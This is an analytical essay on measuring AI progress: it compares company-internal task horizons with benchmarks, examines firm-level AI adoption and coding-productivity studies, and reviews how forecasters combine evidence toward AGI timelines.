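In its September post on research acceleration, OpenAI published monthly figures from January to July on how often AI succeeded at tasks of different lengths inside the company. Google then published a similar chart, though only for one period, when it released its Gemini 4 Argon model. In November, OpenAI published a longer, more detailed series that used a new method.

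The writer and investor Ramez Naam used these figures to estimate 80% time horizons, the length of task at which AI succeeds four times in five. He got about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the AI's tools.

To compare them with benchmarks, he used a rule of thumb that links Epoch's index to METR's horizons. Among the models METR had tested, the 80% horizon doubled with every five index points. On this basis, benchmarks implied a horizon of almost nine hours for OpenAI's models, 33 times as long as the one at OpenAI, and just over six hours for Google's, 41 times as long as the one at Google.

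Naam concludes that the benchmark charts are badly misleading about real work, including the work of improving AI. He argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the charts predicted. He grants that METR's figures may be correct for METR's own tasks.

Some of the gap comes from differences in whose time the charts measure. METR times skilled people who are new to the code, while an expert who knows it well might be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's and Google's task lengths reflect how long their own experts need, a tenfold adjustment would leave gaps of about 3.3 and 4.1 times. A 3.3-fold gap is much less damaging to forecasts than a 33-fold one, because if horizons double every 3.6 months, AI would close the first in about six months and the second in about 18. But ten times is the top of the range, and a threefold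 adjustment would still leave an 11-fold gap at OpenAI.

Ambiguous requests can greatly shorten a measured 80% horizon. Suppose one request in ten is so unclear that no AI could satisfy it. An AI that succeeds on 80% of all requests then succeeds on 89% of the possible ones. If its success rate falls with task length as gradually as Claude Opus 4.5's did on METR's tasks, it would reach 80% on possible tasks that are about 3.3 times as long. Google's nine-minute horizon would become 29 minutes if it hadn't already been corrected for ambiguity. Naam found that the uncertainty in his own correction for OpenAI didn't change his overall conclusions much.

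But real colleagues make ambiguous requests, and a good employee asks what they mean or works it out from context. Removing every unclear request from the data would therefore remove part of the job. The fairest correction would remove only the requests that an experienced colleague couldn't have handled either.

Human help makes the internal horizons look longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. Agents in METR's tests have to finish alone. If OpenAI counted only the tasks its agents finished alone, its horizon would probably be shorter and Naam's gap larger, although people may have less reason to step in during a 16-minute task.

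The choice of tasks could distort the comparison in either direction. Staff probably avoid giving AI jobs they expect it to fail at, which raises its success rate. But as models improve, staff give them harder jobs, which can hide the improvement. Suppose that in June, AI succeeds on 95% of clear requests and 60% of vague ones. Half of the requests are of each kind, so the overall success rate is 77.5%. By October, AI succeeds on 97% of clear requests and 70% of vague ones, but three-quarters of requests are now vague. The overall rate falls slightly, to 76.75%, even though AI has improved at both kinds of work.

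This is a serious objection to Naam's claim about growth, because his argument depends on comparing the same company's tasks in different months. OpenAI could test it by giving new models a fixed sample of old requests, or by having staff assign a random sample of their work to AI. The first option would turn real work into a private benchmark, and the second would waste some staff time.

Even if Naam's short horizons are right, they are compatible with METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has doubled. Researchers don't need a system that succeeds 80% of the time if they can easily try many ideas. If ten independent attempts each have a 20% chance of working, there is an 89% chance that at least one will. The true chance would be lower because similar attempts often fail for the same reason, and someone still has to recognise the attempt that worked. In AI research that can be quick,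 because an experiment often produces a number that the researcher can compare with the previous result.

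## Economic data

An AI researcher can often check a system's work within minutes by running an experiment, but people in most of the economy can't. An AI system could be very capable for years before national statistics showed it, because several things have to happen before it raises measured productivity, the output an economy gets from each hour of work. Firms have to start using the system, and their staff have to change how they do particular tasks. A firm may then have to reorganise before those changes let it produce more. Customers have to want the extra output, and statisticians have to count it.

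A rough formula shows how much can get lost along the way:

gain in output = a × h × g × b.

Here a is the share of workers who use AI, h is the share of their hours in which they use it, g is how much more they produce in those hours, and b is the share of the extra work that reaches customers. The numbers below are invented.

| | a | h | g | b | Gain in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong technology, slow adoption | 20% | 10% | 200% | 50% | 2% |
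| Weak technology, fast adoption | 80% | 25% | 10% | 100% | 2% |

Someone who saw only the last column couldn't tell which economy had the better AI. Yet if workers in the first economy used AI as widely as workers in the second, their gain would be 20%. A small gain in the economic data is therefore consistent with both a weak technology and a strong one that people have barely begun to use. Telling them apart requires evidence from the earlier links.

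### Counting the firms that use AI

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau surveys about 200,000 businesses on whether they have used AI in the last two weeks. It used to ask about AI "in producing goods or services", but in November 2025 it began asking about "any of its business functions", which includes marketing and accounting. The share of firms answering yes jumped from about 10% to 17%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026).

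The Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology V6* explains that a government shutdown interrupted the survey from 1 October to 13 November. Some of the jump could therefore be real growth, but not much. Adoption under the new question rose from 17.3% to 24.6% over the next 46 weeks, according to figures that a healthcare consultant compiled for Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. At that pace, six weeks would add about one percentage point, so the new wording probably accounts for the other six. A chart that joins the two series would overstate the growth in adoption.

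The old wording had misled people in the opposite direction. Between 35% and 40% of American workers said they used AI at work, while only 5–7% of firms did, and several early papers concluded that firms were adopting AI slowly. The St. Louis Fed economists think the gap was mostly due to the question's wording. In Europe, five times as many firms use AI for any purpose as use it for production. Applying that ratio to American firms in early 2025 gives an adoption rate of 34%, twice what the Census Bureau found later that year when it asked the broader question. So the European ratio probably doesn't apply to American firms, or the surveys still differ in some way that affects the answers. For example, the European survey lists eight specific technologies, which may remind people of uses they would otherwise forget.

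The survey's wording changed again in October 2026, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, found that the survey now asks whether a business uses "Super Intelligence or SI", and that it includes a note about the former name and a new list of examples. In the first results, the share of firms answering yes fell from 24.6% to 24.2%, while the share answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. Nobody has established that the new name caused the increase. Among firms that gave a definite answer, the share saying yes rose slightly, from 27.2% to 28.1%, so the small fall in the overall share is poor evidence that any firm gave up AI.

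The Census figure also weights all firms equally, regardless of size. In Willison's chart of the same survey, adoption is 40.7% among firms with at least 250 employees and 21.1% among those with five to nine. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney et al., 2026) reports that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. The weighted figure is the better estimate of the share of workers whose firm uses AI.

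Firms seem able to predict their own adoption of AI. Those surveyed that winter expected the rate to reach 22% within six months, and by July 2026 it was just under that. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that firms' plans at the start of 2025 had also been about right.

Other counts are much higher. Ramp (2026), which sees its business customers' spending, reported in January that 46.6% of businesses were using AI, though its customers may be keener on new software than most firms. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a survey of 2,473 small-business owners who had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme. Of these, 86% used AI, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their main operations.

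A firm that reports using AI may use it very little. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms used AI but that the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Even if AI doubled what executives got done in that time, their total output over a 40-hour week would rise by less than 4%.

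### Much more code, a few more products

Software provides unusually good evidence about the middle of the chain, because programmers' systems record each stage of their work. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within a year, and chose code changes per engineer as the measure. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 code changes from January 2024 to April 2026. The average developer made 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

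AI may not have caused all of that increase. To estimate its share, He et al. compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, then adjusted for how output changed over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Suppose a developer goes from 20 changes a month to 36 after she starts using AI, while her coworkers go from 20 to 24. Her output has grown 1.8 times and theirs 1.2 times, so the estimated effect of AI is to multiply her output by 1.8 / 1.2, or 1.5.

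He and colleagues' main estimate from this method is that AI had multiplied output by 1.46 as of April 2026. The gain averaged 22% over all the months since each developer started using AI. Two other methods, which compare developers only with people who hadn't yet started using AI, gave averages of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these two estimates are too low because the methods attribute too much of the rise in early 2026 to a general trend. But developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A company's claim that AI had doubled its output would be much stronger than these data support.

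Developers apparently didn't split their work into smaller pieces to meet the public target, since the median change grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Output rose mainly after each developer started using AI and changed little when the target was announced to everyone. The records don't show how useful the added code was to customers.

The extra code needed review, and the number of changes per reviewer doubled. The company responded by having AI do more of the reviewing. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes afterwards, which is mildly reassuring, although that measure excludes faults nobody had found yet.

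He and colleagues regard the company as unusually favourable for AI because it didn't limit what developers could spend. Even there, adopting AI raised output by 44% on projects begun since 2022 but by only 12% on older ones, and the 12% increase could be due to chance. A bank that runs on decades-old software might therefore gain less. However, the newer projects also used more modern programming tools, which could explain part of the difference.

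Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured later stages of the work, closer to the customer. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had AI. The table gives the combined effect of automatic code completion, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

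| What Demirer and colleagues counted | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Saved sets of changes ("commits") | 2.8 times |
| Changes submitted for review | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Finished versions released | 1.3 times |

The same tools increased output by 180% measured in commits, but by 30% measured in releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to bottlenecks. People still have to review code, combine it with other code and decide what to release, and more code doesn't help much if they can't keep up. They estimate a low elasticity of substitution, 0.25, which means AI output can't easily take the place of human effort.

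In a simple version of their model, with code and human effort given equal weight, output is

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where X is the amount of code and H is the human effort at the next stage. (The exponent of −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25.) Both start at 1. If AI triples the code and people do no more than before, output rises by 24%. If AI produces unlimited code, output rises by 26%. Almost all of the benefit comes early, and after that only faster reviewing, or AI that can take over the reviewing, makes much difference.

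Releases vary in size, so developers might be putting more into each one, in which case 30% would be too low. Demirer and colleagues therefore also looked at four places where people get software, including Apple's and Google's app stores. More new apps had appeared since mid-2025, especially on Apple's store, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't increased on any of the four. A growing share of new apps had hardly any users. Either many of the extra apps weren't very good, or people need time to discover them, and it isn't yet clear from the data which. The study also leaves out software that companies write for themselves, where AI may be helping more.

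### What firms report about productivity and jobs

Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives, and nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. Employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%.

The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's *Парадоксът на 2026* (2026) reports a revised version from October, based on almost 9,000 executives in seven countries. By then 78% of firms used AI, and executives thought it had added 0.2% a year to productivity. That estimate relies on guesses about what would have happened without AI, and the developers in METR's first trial were wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. Executives see only summaries of the work, so an effect of 0.2% is probably far too small for them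 to notice.

National statistics would also have trouble detecting a modest effect of AI on productivity. Suppose productivity growth normally varies by about one percentage point from year to year. The average over n years then has a standard error of 1/√n points, so a gain of 0.2 points would take 100 years of data to stand out by two standard errors, while a gain of one point would take four. Flat productivity figures can therefore rule out a very large effect fairly soon but provide almost no evidence about a modest one.

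Reorganisation may take longer than buying the technology. The economist Paul David found that electricity raised productivity in American factories only in the 1920s, about four decades after it arrived. According to 24 Chasa, owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and left the rest of the factory as it was, and productivity jumped when they redesigned the factories. The software company's shift to AI reviewers is a small reorganisation of this kind, and it happened within months, so AI won't necessarily take as long as electricity to raise productivity.

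Changes in employment are hard to interpret. If AI lets a firm's engineers finish their work in half the time, the firm might cut half its staff or take on twice as many projects. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 84% of owners who used AI said it hadn't changed their number of staff, 6% said they had cut jobs because of it and 5% said they had added some. The survey is weak evidence about the wider economy, because the owners all came from one training programme and most of them hadn't built AI into their main operations.

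AI might affect young workers first, since firms often give beginners the simple, well-defined tasks that it does best. If the number of programmers in their early twenties falls while the number of nurses of that age doesn't, AI could be the cause. Other possible causes are that software firms hired too many people during an earlier boom, that high interest rates made new projects harder to finance, or that the work moved abroad. Comparing junior programmers with senior ones at the same firms would help, because most of these other causes affect the whole firm. It wouldn't settle the question, since firms often stop hiring beginners first when money is short.

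The unemployment rate among graduates could easily stay flat even if AI changed which jobs they can get. A graduate who trained as a programmer but can only find work in a shop still counts as employed. A flat rate is therefore better evidence against mass job losses than against this kind of shift.

### What customers pay

Sales figures for AI services are available sooner than productivity figures, and they are harder to dismiss than survey answers because customers have spent money. At the company He and colleagues studied, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, so someone there evidently thought it was worth that much.

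But the number of code changes per developer rose only about 1.7 times over the same period, while spending rose about 20 times. Spending per change rose more than tenfold, to about $19. Anyone who used the AI company's revenue from this customer to measure growth in the customer's output would therefore greatly overestimate it.

The price gives only a lower limit on what the buyer expects to gain. If a developer costs her employer $15,000 a month (an invented figure), $856 is less than 6% of that, so the tool would pay for itself if it made her 6% more productive. The employer might expect a gain of 10% or 100% and would pay the same either way. The employer could also be wrong about the gain. Renewals are better evidence than first purchases because the customer has had time to find out how much the tool helps.

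Revenue can also understate how useful AI is, because many people use free versions, and competition can push prices down while use grows.

AI companies often announce a run rate, usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, instead of the revenue they earned over a year. A company that made $500 million last month would have a run rate of $6 billion, even if it made only $3 billion over the past twelve months and several of last month's customers were on short trials. Without an audit, outsiders may not know which month the company chose or whether it counted money that it passes on to a partner. Adding up several companies' figures can also count the same money twice if one company sells an AI model to another that resells it inside a product. A tenfold increase in run rate is still strong evidence that demand has risen a lot, but it is weak evidence about profits or how much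 work the customers got done.

### Gradual adoption, or sudden change inside a few companies

The best argument for waiting for economic data is that the final outcomes it measures, such as how many people use a product, are very hard to game. A company can train a model for a benchmark or calculate its run rate from an unusually good month, but it can't easily make millions of people use an app they don't want. Demirer and colleagues found a large increase in code but no increase in the use of new apps, which is the kind of discrepancy a sceptic would want evidence to reveal.

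Narayanan also gives a reason to expect those data to change slowly. He argues that AI systems will often have to learn to handle unusual cases while doing real work inside organisations, which limits how fast they can improve. People won't accept many serious mistakes in the meantime. Also, when AI takes over some of a job's tasks, employers quickly redefine the job around the tasks that remain.

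Many economists reach a similar conclusion from history. As Cotra summarised their argument for 80,000 Hours, the richest economies have grown by about 2% a year for the past 100 to 150 years. Electricity, television, computers and the internet all arrived in that time, and none produced a visible jump in growth. On this view, new technologies keep growth at 2%, and AI will be the next one to do so. If so, steady growth wouldn't show that AI was useless, because growth might have fallen to 1.5% without it.

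Cotra replies that 2% growth is very fast by historical standards. Growth in 3000 BC may have been about 0.1% a year. One explanation for the acceleration is that more people had more ideas, which let the world feed even more people. If AI and robots could do everything needed to make more AI and robots, a similar loop could run much faster, because building a machine takes less time than raising a child. Sceptics answer that estimates of output thousands of years ago are too unreliable to support this argument, though they accept that growth sped up greatly in the Industrial Revolution.

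In her conversation with Narayanan, Cotra also distinguished the point when AI has taken over every last job from the point when it first has explosive consequences somewhere. The most cautious users, perhaps in medicine and law, determine when the last jobs go, but they have no effect on when the explosive consequences begin. The place to look for those might be inside an AI company that uses its systems almost entirely to build better ones.

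National statistics could easily miss a large speedup in AI research. If 10,000 AI researchers in an economy of 150 million workers each became ten times as productive, total output would rise by about 0.06%, assuming they started out producing as much as the average worker. If they started out producing ten times the average, the rise would still be only about 0.6%. Neither change would stand out from ordinary variation in growth, even though the researchers might be making a decade of progress in a year.

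The events of 2026 fit both Cotra's and Narayanan's views. Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast as before, by METR's estimate, while the share of American firms using AI rose only from about 17% to 25%. Cotra had warned of this pattern, but Narayanan had also predicted that effects on the rest of the world would be gradual whatever happened inside AI companies. Adoption figures can't resolve their disagreement, which is about whether the companies could do something dangerous before their systems have spread.

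Cotra proposed to 80,000 Hours that researchers measure output in the places that have adopted AI most thoroughly. For example, they could check whether a solar-panel factory that had really adopted AI made panels faster or made better ones. Above all, she wanted to track the firms that design chips, manufacture them and build the manufacturing equipment, because growth could become much faster once AI has automated that whole chain. Such measurements could reveal a change long before national averages did. But the first factories to adopt AI this thoroughly would probably be those with the most to gain, so their results would overstate what later adopters could expect.

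## How forecasters combine the evidence

No single kind of evidence can show when AI will be able to do most of an engineer's or a researcher's work. Forecasters have to combine results that differ in quality and often overlap, and they can easily underestimate the overlap.

The software manager in the earlier example thought there was a 20% chance that AI would double her team's output. One high benchmark score, with a likelihood ratio of 1.36, raised that to 25%. Suppose she now sees high scores on five such benchmarks. If the results are independent, she can multiply her odds by 1.36 five times:

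0.25 × 1.36⁵ ≈ 1.16,

which is a probability of about 54%. But if the benchmarks tend to be wrong together, she learns much less from the later ones. A rough correction replaces the number of results, n, with an effective number,

n / (1 + (n − 1)r),

where r is the correlation between their errors. If r is 0.8, five benchmarks count as 1.19 and her belief rises only to about 26%. The last four benchmarks have moved her by one percentage point. Even a thousand would count as no more than 1.25 and leave her at 27%. Statisticians use this formula for averages of overlapping measurements, so it is only approximate here.

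Benchmarks share errors because they leave out the same things. An agent that can't cope with a vague request from a colleague can pass all five tests if none of them includes such a request. Companies also try to make each new model better at many benchmarks at once. Zhu found that a model's average score on eleven benchmarks explained 77% of the variation on a twelfth, which implies a correlation of almost 0.9. The scores would also agree if every benchmark measured usefulness perfectly, so it takes another kind of evidence, such as a trial, to find out how much of the agreement is shared error.

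The manager's trial had a likelihood ratio of 16, which is as much evidence as about nine independent benchmarks provide. If the benchmarks had a correlation of 0.8, no number of them could match it. An audit can outweigh many benchmark scores for the same reason. METR's team at Anthropic looked at staffing, spending and interviews, which are unlikely to be wrong in the same way as a programming test. But the estimate that METR could publish came from benchmark scores. Someone who had already counted Claude's public scores should add only the evidence from the unreleased models and the other sources.

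Expert opinions overlap too, so three experts who have read the same report and discussed it with one another provide closer to one piece of evidence than to three. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes several alarming predictions from November, including one from Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who saw a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people. The article adds that the people making these predictions belong to a small community, and that METR's report was the most influential new evidence.

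### Extending a trend to a milestone

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over programming and then advances to superintelligence during 2027. The group also maintains a mathematical model. Its first milestone is the automated coder, an AI for which the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The version that the AI Futures Project described in August 2026 works roughly like this:

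1. Estimate how capable the best models are and how fast they are improving. The group used a score of 161 on Epoch's index, rising by 15 points a year.
2. Choose an anchor, something measurable that grows with capability, and guess what level it will have reached when the automated coder arrives.
3. Extend the anchor's trend to that level, allowing for changes in computing power, staff and AI's own help with research.
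4. Repeat the calculation with many values for the uncertain inputs, which gives a range of dates with probabilities.

The group's favourite anchor is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. In the simplest version, the part of the uplift above 1 grows exponentially:

u(t) − 1 = (u₀ − 1) × 2^(t/d),

where u₀ is today's uplift, t is time and d is the doubling time. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. The quantity u − 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That puts the automated coder in about May 2028.

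The estimate depends heavily on today's uplift, which nobody has measured well. Kokotajlo regards 1.04 as something like a lower bound, based on METR's second trial of developers. Starting from 1.04 would lengthen the estimate from 21 months to 44. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 4 in April. Starting from 4, with the doubling time of 3.6 months that Kokotajlo also considers, would shorten the estimate to less than ten months.

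The growth rate relies largely on surveys in which Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 1.25 and then, seven months later, 4. Kokotajlo argues that the trend is informative even if staff exaggerate, unless they have started to exaggerate more. But the two figures may not be comparable, because the first is a median among people selected for heavy use of Claude Code and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey.

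METR's time horizon is easier to measure than uplift, but it is much harder to say what horizon an automated coder would need. METR isn't sure that any finite horizon would be enough. A forecaster who thinks real work is much messier than METR's tasks can require a longer horizon to account for the difference. If horizons double every 3.6 months, requiring a horizon of a year instead of a month delays the forecast by about 13 months. Forecasters also disagree about whether horizons will keep doubling at a steady rate or speed up.

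The last anchor is the leading AI company's annualized revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch's index. Customers pay for real usefulness, so revenue is less artificial than a benchmark. But it also grows when a company devotes more of its computers to customers or raises its profit margin. Although Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, the forecasters expect growth to slow, so they use a median of five to seven times a year. If the automated coder corresponds to 20 times today's revenue (an invented figure), reaching it would take 16 months at tenfold annual growth and 22 months at fivefold.

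Each forecaster decides how much weight to give each anchor, and all give uplift the most. The anchors produced similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. This is probably a weak reason for confidence, because the same few people chose the inputs for all three anchors and each calculation uses the same estimate of how fast capability is growing. Kokotajlo also partly deferred to a colleague, Eli Lifland, when estimating the doubling time for uplift, so the forecasters' separate estimates are not fully independent. The group acknowledges that it may have been unconsciously biased towards its existing views, though its members mostly tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs.

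The forecasters then adjust the model's output by hand. Lifland moves the date later to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. He did the same in 2025, when an earlier model gave December 2028 for a similar but somewhat harder milestone and he chose 2030. In August he still thought 2030 looked better. Brendan Halstead considered the model overconfident, so he cut its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%.

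### How one report moved the forecasts

The group had already moved its forecasts earlier during the year. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). It changed only slightly in August, before METR published its assessment of Anthropic.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took METR's estimates of a twofold acceleration, about 80% of it due to AI, to mean that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. (That is slightly below the 1.8 from simple proportion, but taking the 80% on a logarithmic scale gives 1.74.)

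Speeding up overall research progress by a factor of 1.7 is more impressive than making each researcher 1.7 times as productive, because research also needs computing power, which AI does not supply. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, for example, had privately estimated that AI made research labour 1.7 times as productive. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in his account of METR's assessment that Greenblatt expected overall progress to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

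Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the AI Futures model had estimated less than a 4% chance of a factor of at least 1.7 by November. The forecasters therefore tried several other methods. They used a later milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. A company would rather have only such systems than the best human researchers in the world without any AI.

| Method | When the superhuman AI researcher arrives |
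|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste, the ability to choose promising experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research AI carries out | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only runs of the AI Futures model with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

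The last method deserves the most caution. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, it discards more than 96% of the model's runs and relies on the few that matched. Those runs have unusual settings, and the low probability the model gave to the result is also a reason to doubt the model. When Lifland and colleagues also required the speed-up to be 1.2 times in May, the date moved later. They looked for what had gone wrong with the model but reached no firm conclusions.

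Filtering the runs also treats METR's estimate as certain. Suppose, for illustration, that METR would report a speed-up this large with a probability of 0.8 if it were real and 0.1 if it weren't. The report then has a likelihood ratio of 8, which should move someone who started at 4% to 25% and someone who started at 20% to 67%. Readers who trusted METR equally could therefore reach very different beliefs.

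All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35–65% chance that an AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent. They warned that the modelling might contain errors, though probably none that would change the main conclusions.

A more basic limitation is that most of METR's evidence is not public. Cotra works at METR, but she says in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that she wasn't part of the project and hadn't seen the unredacted report. A sceptic quoted in Mother Jones thought the report was "missing too much", and Cotra agreed that the debate urgently needed more and better evidence.

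### Asking a panel

A panel can include people who would never accept the AI Futures Project's model. LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, asks 100 to 200 people for predictions about the next six months, year and five years. They include superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting geopolitical events. Mogensen and Stockton explain in *Beyond benchmarks* that the questions cover benchmark scores and events such as companies reporting that AI has slowed their hiring, or an AI planning a real-world event. Panellists give reasons for their predictions, so readers can later check whose reasoning led to the most accurate ones.

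The usual summary of a panel's forecasts is the median, which a few extreme answers can't move far. But the median doesn't combine what the panellists know. Suppose five people start at 20%, and each moves to 25% after learning of a different, independent benchmark result. The median is then 25%, although someone who knew all five results would be at about 51%. If all five had learned of the same result, 25% would be right. Panellists who mostly read the same public news are closer to the second case. A few with inside knowledge could be right and still barely affect the median.

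The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's answers from April and May on artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that does better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median panellist gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median forecast for its arrival was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Allowing for the chance that it doesn't, the experts' answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. People often quote such years without mentioning the assumption.

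### Comparing whole worldviews

In their 2025 conversation, Narayanan told Cotra that forecasting questions with clear yes-or-no answers tend to be very narrow. He suggested predicting "at the level of worldviews" instead. People with rival views of AI would list what each view leads them to expect, gather the relevant data, and then judge which view had fared better. His own claim that the outside world limits the speed of AI development is too broad for a forecasting website, but people could test it this way.

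Cotra and Narayanan discussed several observations that might separate their views. One is how well training on games and other simulations transfers to messy tasks such as booking flights. If a company could develop a real-world skill, such as driving or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client, almost entirely in a laboratory, that would count against Narayanan's speed limit. He would also find it "super convincing" if a small team built an agent that could reliably shop or plan a wedding, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell, because he doesn't expect cost to be a barrier for long. A personal assistant that worked well enough for him to use would also shift his view considerably.

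The essay *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, written around the start of 2025, applies a similar method in detail. In its slow scenario, AI gets better at well-defined problems but not at others, and by 2035 it has changed the economy without transforming it. In the fast scenario, training on problems with clear answers also improves performance on messy ones, agents become widely useful in 2026, and at least one major breakthrough happens each year. Even in that scenario, the essay's author struggled to imagine AGI before the end of 2028.

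Some of the indicators now clearly favour the fast scenario. One was unambiguously superhuman scores on tests such as FrontierMath, which Epoch now considers partly saturated. Others are harder to judge, such as firms' slow adoption of AI. According to the essay, this wouldn't be evidence against fast progress if the obstacles were habit or regulation and didn't hold back AI development itself.

Another indicator shows why the wording of such predictions matters. In the essay's slow scenario, AI speeds up the people seeking new breakthroughs "by only a factor of two" over the decade to 2035. Less than two years after the essay, METR estimated that Anthropic's overall rate of progress had doubled, mostly because of AI. The matching numbers do not by themselves support the slow scenario, because METR's estimate measures overall progress rather than the speed of people's work, and it came early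 in the period the essay covers.

Supporters of a vague worldview can also reconcile it with almost any result by deciding afterwards what they would have expected. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* addresses this problem by defining Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" precisely enough to be proved false and working out what would have to happen along the way. Its author thought the prediction unlikely to come true but gave Anthropic some credit for making it. Intermediate predictions let people judge a view before its final deadline, which matters if the predicted event is dangerous.

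### How well forecasters have done

For about 18 months before October 2026, most forecasters expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what these leaders predicted would happen in six months took six to 18. He says that he also underestimated progress.

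The Forecasting Research Institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its LEAP panel is substantially underestimating AI progress. The panel isn't necessarily underestimating how fast the economy will change, since adoption could lag behind capability.

Cotra's record shows why a missed median can be a poor measure of skill. In January she predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be above 40. The earlier trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Soon afterwards METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and she wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. By November, the best models were reportedly at about a working week on METR's new tasks. If that is 40 hours, the result is at her 80th percentile, and good forecasters should see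 one result in five land above that point. Mogensen and Stockton report that she placed third among forecasters predicting AI progress in 2025.

*AI 2027* is unusually easy to check because it gave numbers and dates. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the actual change in each measure with the predicted change. They concluded in February that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, an event predicted for December 2027, 32 months after publication, would happen after 49 months, in about May 2029.

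The result depends on how the measures are combined. Averaging by category of prediction gave 58–66%, but across individual predictions the mean was 75% and the median 84%. Counting predictions individually gives more weight to categories with many predictions, even if those predictions tend to be right or wrong together. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer averaging by category, which is sensible, but they were grading their own work. A preliminary analysis in July raised the estimate to 75%.

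In August, the AI Futures Project put the pace of progress at 70–90% of the scenario's. The group had dropped some older predictions, including those about mid-2025 benchmarks. Uplift, the measure closest to real research, was much further behind than the others, partly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. Three months later, Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's report that AI's effect on the speed of progress was five months ahead of the scenario. Such a large swing in three months probably reflects both real acceleration and how poorly anyone could measure that effect before.

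Other forecasters who worked on *AI 2027* thought from the beginning that its pace was too fast. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-wrote the scenario's timelines forecast, predicted that superhuman coders would take about three times as long to arrive as the AI Futures forecasters expected.

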